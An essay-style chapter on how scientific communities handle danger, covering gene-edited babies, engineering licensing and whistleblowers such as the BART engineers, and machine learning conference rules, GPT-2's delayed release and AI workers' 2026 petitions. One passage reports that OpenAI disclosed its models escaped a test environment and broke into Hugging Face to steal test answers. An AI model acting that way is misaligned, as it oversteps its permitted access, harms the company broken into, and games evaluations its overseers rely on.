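Genome-editing researchers understood the general danger by January 2015, almost four years before the twins were born, when some of them met in California to discuss it. Only a few dozen people knew about the actual experiment, some of them more than a year in advance. Emails and messages from the time confirm much of this, but several of the people involved have given only brief statements or none.

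Academies could call summits and write reports, and journals and funders could refuse to publish or fund offenders. None of them could have stopped a researcher with his own money and access to a fertility clinic. In 1974 biologists had to ask a few laboratories for plasmids, but by 2015, as Baltimore and colleagues pointed out, any researcher who knew molecular biology could use CRISPR.

The field gave up very little by showing restraint, since most CRISPR researchers worked on somatic treatments, plants or basic biology and had no plans to make gene-edited babies. The people who knew about the experiment were the ones who could have sacrificed something, and they did not.

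The law changed more than the field did. China tightened its rules and in 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Nobody has announced another birth, but bans in many countries, the technical difficulties and the example of a prison sentence also discourage people, so this can't be credited to the 61 statements alone.

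## Engineering societies and the duty to protect the public

In the United States and Canada, only a licensed engineer may approve the design of a public bridge, and a licensing board can end an engineer's career by withdrawing the licence. Biologists don't need a licence to practise, so no academy could take one away from He Jiankui. Engineers therefore come closer than chemists, physicists or biologists to meeting Peter French's criteria for an organised group.

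### Licences, codes and discipline

To get a licence from a state board, an American engineering graduate usually passes an examination on the fundamentals, works for about four years, and then passes a second examination in a speciality such as civil engineering. A licensed engineer may seal drawings, which means stamping and signing them to take legal responsibility for the design. An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse to seal it. The client may look for somebody else, but the second engineer has to follow the same rules and risks the same penalty for breaking them. A physicist who turned down weapons work in 1985 could not assume that whoever took the job instead would be bound by such rules.

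Licensing boards do use their power to revoke engineers' licences. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. A later change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper one's connections, and nobody redid the calculation. Missouri eventually revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

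Professional societies are separate from these boards, and membership is voluntary. The two most important here are the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Each has a code of ethics and can punish members who break it. Under the bylaws of IEEE (2022), anyone may file a complaint. If it goes to a hearing, two thirds of the hearing board must find against the member, and two thirds of the directors must then agree. Penalties range from a letter of reprimand to expulsion. At ASCE, expulsion required a three-quarters vote of the whole board under ASCE (2008). But an expelled member can keep both licence and job, so the societies' penalties are much weaker than the state's.

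### From loyalty to public safety

The societies did not always see protecting the public as their main purpose. In May 1889 a dam owned by a club of rich industrialists broke above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and killed more than 2,200 people. ASCE investigated, but its president, who had connections to one of the club's members, ordered the report sealed. ASCE (2020) discusses a researcher's conclusion that the report was misleading because the investigators did not want to displease powerful men. ASCE did not adopt its first code of ethics for another 25 years.

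The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, worked from New York. He had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, and the designers did not recalculate the bridge's weight until much of the steel was already made. That August, inspectors noticed that some compression members were bending, and the engineers spent weeks disagreeing about the cause. The young inspector on site, who saw the danger most clearly but had no authority to stop the work, travelled to New York to see Cooper. Cooper telegraphed the steel company in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge, but the order did not reach the site in time, and 75 workers died that afternoon. A royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the steel company's designer.

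Disasters like these led to licensing laws more directly than to better codes. California began registering civil engineers in 1929, the year after the St. Francis Dam burst north of Los Angeles and killed more than 400 people. Dyrud examines the dam's collapse as a failure of engineering ethics. Texas followed in 1937, after a gas explosion destroyed a school. The Quebec Bridge collapse is less directly linked to licensing, since the first Canadian provinces to require licences did so in 1920. Wyoming passed the first American state licensing law in 1907 because untrained people were submitting maps to claim water rights.

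The codes changed more slowly. ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* gives the headings of a 1907 draft code by electrical engineers. The draft dealt first with the engineer's relations to employers and clients, then with who owned the records of the work, and only then with the public.

| Year | Body | What the code asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of IEEE | Put the client's or employer's interests first, but disclose dangers to the public |
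| 1914 | ASCE | Six rules about clients and colleagues, none about the public |
| 1947 | Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of several societies | Have "due regard" for public safety |
| 1974 | The same council | Hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount" |
| 1976 | ASCE | The same |
| 2017 | IEEE | The same |

"Due regard" and "paramount" lead to different results when duties conflict. If an employer tells an engineer to keep quiet about a cracked beam, an engineer with due regard for safety must consider the danger but could still decide that loyalty matters more. If safety is paramount, it outranks loyalty. However, no bridge or railway is perfectly safe, and the clause doesn't specify how large a risk must be before it counts.

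### The Bay Area Rapid Transit case

The Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART) built a 75-mile railway around San Francisco on which an automatic system would control trains running at up to 80 miles an hour. Westinghouse won the contract for the control system in 1967. *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, by Stephen Unger, an engineer at Columbia University, is the fullest account of what went wrong. Unger took the dismissed engineers' side, but he worked from more than 40 documents.

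Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, thought nobody was supervising Westinghouse properly. He wrote five memos to his managers, the first in April 1969, and in one report he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average in the finished system. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, raised similar concerns, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised testing, and to opening dates he considered unrealistic.

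In late 1971 the three bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get management's attention and thought publicity would be the worst outcome. Helix took the story to the press anyway. At a public meeting in February 1972, an outside consultant presented the criticisms to the board, which backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management then found out who had talked to Helix. In early March it told the three to resign, and when they refused, it dismissed them without giving written reasons.

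The railway opened that September. Three weeks later the control system failed, and a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers. A panel of senior engineers and a state investigation broadly confirmed the three men's concerns. The state investigation was prompted by a report from the California Society of Professional Engineers, which Bruder had asked for help. The society considered going to court for the three men but never did. Roy Anderson, who wrote its report, later asked in *Ethical professionals without support* whether engineering societies as they then existed could protect members who put the public first, and concluded that "the answer probably is no" (Anderson, 1974).

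The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. Unger and his colleagues on an IEEE committee pressed the institute to help the engineers, and on 9 January 1975 it filed an amicus curiae brief, a submission by someone who is not a party to the case. The brief took no position on what had happened at BART but, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, asked for two rulings.

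1. Evidence about professional ethics is relevant and admissible.
2. Every engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety. An employer who dismisses an engineer for doing so therefore breaks the contract.

The second ruling requested in the brief would have mattered far beyond BART. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and a code of ethics binds only the members who accept it. The ruling would have required employers to respect the duty too. A judge might have worried that any dismissed engineer could then claim to have been protecting the public, but courts could test such claims against memos like Hjortsvang's.

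The court never ruled, because BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. They were short of money, and their case was weakened because they had falsely told management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. The timing suggests that the brief helped, although several official reports had also criticized BART by then. In 1980 the Supreme Court of New Jersey partly accepted a similar argument in the case of Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected to testing a drug. It ruled against Pierce, but accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy and that an employee dismissed for following such a policy may sue.

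### What IEEE members can count on

In 1978 IEEE set up a committee that could discipline members for breaking its code of ethics and also support those who got into trouble for following it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the institute soon supported Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after warning that a new police dispatch system would slow New York's emergency calls. It later backed Salvador Castro, whose employer had fired him after he found a fault in an infant incubator. In 1996 volunteers started a telephone hotline for members facing ethical problems.

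IEEE's leaders closed the hotline within about two years and removed several of its supporters from the committees. A former president of the institute had argued that it should stay out of ethical disputes between members and their employers. In 2005 this became a written rule that the committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes" (quoted in Elden, 2015, *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*). Walter Elden, who had served on the committee, suspects that members with management jobs wanted to protect employers, but this is only one participant's guess, as IEEE apparently never published its reasons. A society might also stay out of such disputes because lawsuits are expensive and because it could take the wrong side without knowing all the facts.

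Elden and other retired members campaigned against the rule. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, written by the campaigners, reports that the board restored advice and support in November 2017, but Elden's article in *IEEE Spectrum* describes the "dark period" as still going on more than twenty years after it began. Under the 2022 bylaws, IEEE "may offer support" to people whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code, but only on issues of ethical principle. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes the committee's work as advising the board, recommending education and overseeing discipline. According to IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, the institute's reporting line gives no legal advice and accepts only complaints clearly connected to IEEE itself. An engineer in Hjortsvang's position could ask for help today but would be unwise to rely on getting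 it.

The support a society gives its members affects what it can fairly demand of them. On Hindriks's account, how much a person must do depends partly on how burdensome it is. A society that pays for a lawyer or helps a dismissed member find work makes speaking up less burdensome, so its members have fewer excuses for silence. Merely adding a sentence to its code leaves the whole burden on them.

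### Expelled for exposing a fraud

In January 1932 ASCE expelled two members who had helped to expose a fraud. Hoke (2017), the society's general counsel, retells the story from a pamphlet that one of them published in 1955. No records of the case survive in ASCE's archives, so the board's side is missing.

Los Angeles County hired contractors in 1928 to build a dam on the San Gabriel River. The contract paid $3 for each cubic yard they dug above the streambed but less than 40 cents below it. After a landslide, engineers found that the rock could not safely support the dam, and the county abandoned the project. By then the contractors had done much of the digging above the streambed but little below it. A newspaper editor asked one of the two engineers to recommend an independent surveyor, and he recommended the other. The survey found that the county had paid more than $700,000 for over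 250,000 cubic yards of digging outside the limits on the drawings.

Some engineers felt that this insulted the county's chief flood-control engineer, and they retaliated. Somebody accused the surveyor of "gross incompetence" before the state licensing board. A member of ASCE's own board testified against him, but the licensing board dismissed the charge. ASCE still expelled both men for "bringing on a brother engineer injury to his reputation". Months later, investigators discovered that a county supervisor had taken $80,000 in bribes from the contractors, who settled with the county for $740,000. The county formally thanked the two engineers, but ASCE refused to take them back for the next two decades.

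The code of the time banned only "false" or "malicious" attacks on another engineer, and Hoke doubts that an honest report would count as either today. So the board seems to have gone further than its own rule. Still, the code contained only duties to clients and colleagues, so the two men could not cite any part of it in their defence. Lefevere and Schliesser would say that the community's standards were themselves at fault. In 1961 ASCE added a note that engineers still had a moral obligation to report unethical conduct to the proper authorities, and in 1967 it stopped letting current board members investigate complaints that they would later judge.

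### Most engineers need no licence

American states generally exempt engineers from licensing if they work for manufacturers or other industrial companies. By a common estimate, only about one in five American engineers has a licence. The people who design a car's brakes, an incubator or a train's control system usually don't need one. Companies argue that they are already liable for faulty products, which is true, but a court usually considers a product only after it has hurt somebody. Elden thinks corporate influence within the electrical engineers' society helped bring about the exemption.

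Unlicensed engineers may still follow a code, but the evidence that codes change behaviour is mixed. In 2008 Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of company codes. About 35 per cent found that the codes worked, 33 per cent found no significant effect, and most of the rest found weak or mixed effects. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, made no detectable difference to their answers. This was a weak test, since a code may work mainly through years of training, or by giving an engineer something to cite in an argument with a manager. But it suggests that handing out a code is unlikely to change much by itself.

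### Why software licensing stalled

In 1993 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began working together to make software engineering a profession. They produced a joint code of ethics in 1999. By then Texas had started to license software engineers, and the two societies had to decide whether to help write a licensing examination.

ACM withdrew from work on the Texas licensing examination for software engineers after consulting experts. Some of them hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but most feared that ACM's involvement would look like an endorsement and give people false confidence that experts knew how to keep the public safe. ACM's council agreed with the majority. ACM later left the joint committee too, because it judged that the licensing system for engineers did not suit software, and the joint work ended in June 2000 (*ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*,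 Communications of the ACM, 2002).

ACM's argument has merit. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and compare it with an accepted safety margin, but in 2000 nobody could do the equivalent for a large program. An examination might therefore have tested textbook knowledge and certified people who were not safe to practise. The argument's weakness is that companies went on selling the software. If nobody knew how to make a program safe, that was also a reason to restrict where people could use it.

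IEEE carried on and, with the National Society of Professional Engineers and the Texas board, developed a national software engineering examination that first ran in 2013, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, which administers American engineering licensing examinations, ended it after April 2019. It reported that only 81 people had taken the examination in five sittings and that 19 had registered for April 2018. The low numbers are unsurprising, since hardly any employer required the licence and the law let almost everyone work without it.

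Canada tried to reserve the title "engineer" for licensed people. *Microsoft gives up the title engineer in Canada*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Microsoft at one point agreed to stop calling its Canadian trainees "certified system engineers". But a protected title only controls what people call themselves, so anyone can write the same program as a "developer". Alberta dropped the restriction for software engineers in 2023.

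### Codes and licences for AI developers

ACM's code, revised in 2018, makes the public good "always the primary consideration", close to the engineers' "paramount". Under it, members should report signs of risk and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should also take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Taken literally, this would rule out releasing many AI models. ACM can expel members who violate the code, but AI developers don't have to join.

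Most proposals to license AI would license companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a similar requirement. Like an operating permit for a nuclear power station, a company licence can be used to stop a dangerous project, but it gives the company's engineers no independent standing to object.

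Other proposals would license the people who work on AI. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argued in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024) that AI engineers should need specific training and a licence, and that courts should hold them to professional standards as they do doctors. In Britain, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has called for technologists in high-stakes AI roles to register as professionals and meet ethical standards.

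ACM's old objection applies to these proposals as well, because examiners would need an accepted way to tell whether a model is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also argues that safety belongs to a whole system of people, organisations and incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger. If the paper is right, examining engineers one at a time would miss much of the risk. A licence would help most if it came with authority, for instance if a company could not release a model until a licensed engineer had signed for it, and if that engineer could refuse without losing the job. The Quebec inspector and the BART engineers were competent but lacked this authority.

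### The four questions

The engineers who saw danger in these cases saw it early. Hjortsvang wrote his first memo more than three years before the accident at Fremont, and people at the Quebec Bridge had weeks of warning. Engineers write reports and memos as part of their jobs, so the evidence of what they knew is better than the recollections historians often have to use. In the case of software, the profession's largest society mainly recognized that it did not know how to guarantee safety.

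Many bodies could act for engineers, but each had only part of the power, and employers decided whether the trains ran. State boards can stop a person from practising, but they have no authority over most engineers in industry. Societies can write codes and defend members, but ETHW reports that IEEE's constitution bars it from collective bargaining, so it cannot be the kind of union Kourany has in mind.

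Individual engineers bore most of the consequences. The three at BART lost their jobs, and Blankenzee said that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. In 1978 IEEE's committee gave each of the three a certificate and $750. The institute itself paid for a legal brief. At ASCE, two honest members suffered because the society was loyal to a third.

Licensing laws are the clearest result of the engineering societies' efforts, since they let a state revoke the licenses of engineers like the two in Kansas City. Legislators passed several of these laws after disasters, when voters were demanding action, so the societies can claim only part of the credit. The BART engineers' warning led to an investigation and, after BART had spent millions more, to a control system that Unger says works very well. Nearly every engineering code now calls public safety "paramount," but the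 codes have not given most engineers the power to stop unsafe work or protection from dismissal if they try.

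## What machine learning researchers have done as a community

Machine learning researchers need to get their papers accepted, so the organisers of the field's three largest conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, can set conditions for them. A professional society could only recommend such conditions, because researchers do not need a licence to work. Researchers have also acted together outside the conferences, mostly by signing pledges, open letters and petitions.

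### What conferences ask of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that this did not apply to them. The organisers said that reviewers would not reject a paper just for a weak statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds however good the science was. Politi wants members of a field to check on each other, and this was an easy way to try it, since reviewers were going to read the papers anyway.

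For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference, almost 1,900 of them, and compared them by country, type of employer and subject. The statements varied widely in length and in whether they discussed harms as well as benefits, which the researchers attributed to weak incentives and unclear guidance. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the same statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The sample covered subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some statements were far more specific than others.

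*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed 231 statements from the 2021 conference to see who researchers thought should deal with the harms of their work. Some researchers described precautions they could take themselves. Others wrote as if the consequences were beyond their control or the responsibility of whoever used the method.

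None of these studies can show whether the requirement changed anyone's research. An abandoned project produces no paper, so it would not appear in a collection of published statements. An effect is also unlikely because authors usually write the statement after they finish the work. The influenza researchers' pause in 2012 had the same problem, since it came after their most controversial experiments.

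In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, and expanded its ethics review, in which specialists comment on papers that other reviewers have flagged. The conference still uses the checklist and rejects papers that leave it out. Three of the questions concern possible harm: whether the work follows the conference's code of ethics, whether the paper discusses the work's effects on society, and whether the authors have taken precautions before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" to a question and explain why.

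The ICML conference has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a ready-made one, which says that the work may have many consequences and that none needs highlighting. Because authors can copy this statement, the rule probably doesn't make many of them think about the consequences of their work. ICLR's 2026 conference expected authors to follow a code of ethics and encouraged but did not require an ethics statement. The conferences also have little power over frontier AI companies, which can train and sell a model without submitting a paper about it.

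### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It instead released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger versions in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

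Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others complained that they could not check its results. The delay was also hard to enforce, because OpenAI had to persuade other researchers one at a time not to release their own versions, much as Leo Szilard had to persuade physicists in 1939 to withhold their work on fission. In August two graduate students at Brown University announced that they had recreated the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

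GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, like most recombinant DNA. OpenAI's better argument for holding it back was that the field needed practice in withholding work before it built something dangerous. OpenAI kept up part of that practice with its next model, GPT-3, which people could use only through the company's servers. Companies now commonly offer their strongest models this way. But this also protects a valuable product, so it is hard to tell whether they do it out of caution or for commercial reasons. Other companies, including Meta, have published models for anyone to download.

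By 2026 the US government had taken over some decisions about releasing AI models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials later forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

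### Pledges and open letters, 2018 to 2025

Campaign groups organised the best-known statements of these years, and researchers signed them alongside other people.

| Date | Organiser | What the signers said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | They would not take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons | No treaty, and armies kept developing such weapons |
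| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Companies should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company stopped |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The world should treat extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Britain hosted a summit of governments on AI safety that November |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Companies carried on |

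The signers promised something about their own conduct only in 2018. Most of them did not work on weapons, so they gave up about as little as the Göttingen physicists had. The March 2023 letter asked companies to give up much more, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026), "It was not heeded." Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he founded his own AI company.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) was a single sentence about the risk of extinction, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Its stated aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It succeeded, partly because it required nothing of anyone. It may also have helped bring about the British summit, though ChatGPT had already caught governments' attention.

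In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 130,000 people signed. Anyone could sign, so the signatures are better evidence of public concern than of what researchers think.

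### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human oversight. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies to keep to the same limits. They argued that the government was trying to set the companies against each other, and that this would work only if staff at each company did not know the others' positions.

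Signing the letter resembles Fleisher and Šešelja's beach example, in which each parent has to say that they are willing to take the boat. The signers also acted against their commercial interest by defending a competitor. Within days the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and said it contained the same two limits, which critics doubted. The letter may have made those limits harder for OpenAI to leave out, but it did not keep the companies united.

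### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of AI companies published a petition to the US government. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

The reasoning in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has four steps.

1. Leading companies think they could soon automate AI research.
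2. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Society may therefore need to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They also did not say what the tools would be. Nolan reports that the companies want a neutral way to verify that a slowdown is happening, with the same rules for everyone at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control.

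On the first day, 867 people signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic had the most signers, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Within days there were 1,324 signers, including the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison.

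Most employees did not sign the petition. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These figures are rough, and many of the employees counted are not researchers. A much larger share of the best-known people signed, so the petition is good evidence of what research leaders at these companies think and weaker evidence of what their staff think. Academics were not able to sign it.

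OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic wanted tools that included "the ability to slow it", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company's researchers had helped to shape the petition and that he had discussed pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The petition's signers were asking for something that two of their employers also wanted, unlike the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", who had put pressure on their employers.

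### The government's response

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but a month later had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition, calling on the industry to slow down. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI had agreed, according to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

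President Donald Trump blamed the executives' warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His answer applies to the petitioners too. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed some guardrails but saw no reason to panic.

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then got 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, October 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). But the administration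 is mainly trying to beat China, so it has little reason to help build a system that could slow both countries down.

### Objections and replies

Critics suspected the signers of wanting rules that would keep out competitors, or of advertising how powerful their products were. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump and his allies similarly dismissed the executives' concerns in September as overblown or self-serving. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that he believes every signer he knows is sincere. That is probably true, but a sincere employee of a leading company can still favour rules that preserve its lead. Investors' reaction is better evidence against the accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the executives'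 call in September, so a real slowdown could be expensive for the companies and for employees who own shares in them.

O'Callahan also argues that an agreement with China is possible because losing control of AI would be as bad for China as for anyone else, though the two sides would need ways to check on each other. He adds that leading Chinese companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. This last point is weak because a company could keep publishing one model while secretly training a better one.

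Others objected that the petition's wording was too vague. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through it clause by clause and complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break into companies, as OpenAI's had just done, or machines that replace humanity. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He called the petition progress, but thought people would consider such a response "laughably negligent in any mature field of engineering".

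thezvi agrees with much of this but defends the ambiguity, since a call to "stop" would have lost many signatures. The signers did disagree with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed was against stopping. Wording that suits both of them shows agreement on rather little. The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 named two types of experiment, so everyone could tell who was complying. Nobody can comply with *Pacing the Frontier* or break it.

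The signers also did not promise to do anything themselves. Several replied that no company could usefully stop alone. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Hindriks's thresholds partly support the signers. If one company's halt would hardly improve the chance of a good outcome, its staff may have no duty to halt, but they still have a duty to try to persuade others. This would excuse only their failure to stop alone. The signers could have promised to stop if their competitors did, or asked their employers to start work on the tools at once. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, asked for the latter in a comment beside his signature.

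A commenter on thezvi's post thought that letters from staff work when they put pressure on management. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees helped get Altman reinstated after the board dismissed him. The commenter expected a letter addressed to Washington to do no better than the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. That comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, who helped put atomic energy under civilian control, but they had a bill in Congress to support, while the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had nothing as specific to support.

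### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its attempt to gain power. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, although the centre wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition. Leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement, and the institute published a page supporting it.

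The centre made three charges against Anthropic. The first was that the company warns about recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better ones, but presents it to investors as an advantage. The second was that it weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the third was that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. On the first charge, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites the company's filing for the share sale, in which Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing over 90 per cent of its own code.

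The signers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they singled out Anthropic because it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It is somewhat odd to condemn the company that warned people most clearly, but a company that understands a danger has less excuse for adding to it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remained true to its vision and wanted to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. This general defense does not answer the three charges. The strategy is reasonable if competitors copy Anthropic's precautions, but they have fewer to copy now that the company has given up its commitment to pause.

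The dispute has also divided people who work on AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### Were these acts of the field?

Conference rules on impact statements are the closest machine learning researchers have come to acting as a community. Researchers run the conferences, and the rules apply to every author who submits a paper, including those who think impact statements are a waste of time. By contrast, OpenAI alone decided to withhold GPT-2, and the rest of the field could copy or ignore that decision.

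The statements from 2018 to 2025 were campaigns that many researchers supported. Their signatures gave the campaigns authority but did not bind or represent colleagues who had not signed. The same is true of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and only a minority of its signers do machine learning research. The signers include Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as well as novelists, lawyers, philosophers and the geneticist George Church.

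The two employee letters of 2026 are harder to classify. The signers belonged to a handful of companies and could not speak for academics or for researchers in China. But they and their employers build the models, so they have more power over the technology than all university departments would have by voting together. Schulman hoped that *Pacing the Frontier* would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. On Fleisher and Šešelja's account, the signers have told each other about a way to act and said that somebody may need to use it, but they will not be a mobilised group until they agree on a plan.

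### The four questions

Machine learning researchers have discussed the dangers of AI unusually openly. By May 2023 the heads of three leading companies had signed a warning about the risk of extinction, and in July 2026 research leaders described the risk of automated AI research, which they thought was still to come. Researchers therefore cannot later claim that they were not warned. But petitions show only what their signers believe, so surveys are a better guide to how many of their colleagues agree.

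Conference organisers can decide what authors must include in their papers, but they have no control over which models companies train. A few executives and chief scientists could slow much of the most advanced work, much as a few laboratory heads could have kept fission secret in 1939. In September 2026 they agreed in public that the work should slow down, but each still had reason to wait for the others to act first.

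Most of these acts required very little sacrifice. An impact statement takes an author perhaps an hour, and OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 by only nine months. Supporting a rival against the Defense Department was riskier. Almost a quarter of the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, so some employees apparently expected trouble even with their employers' endorsement.

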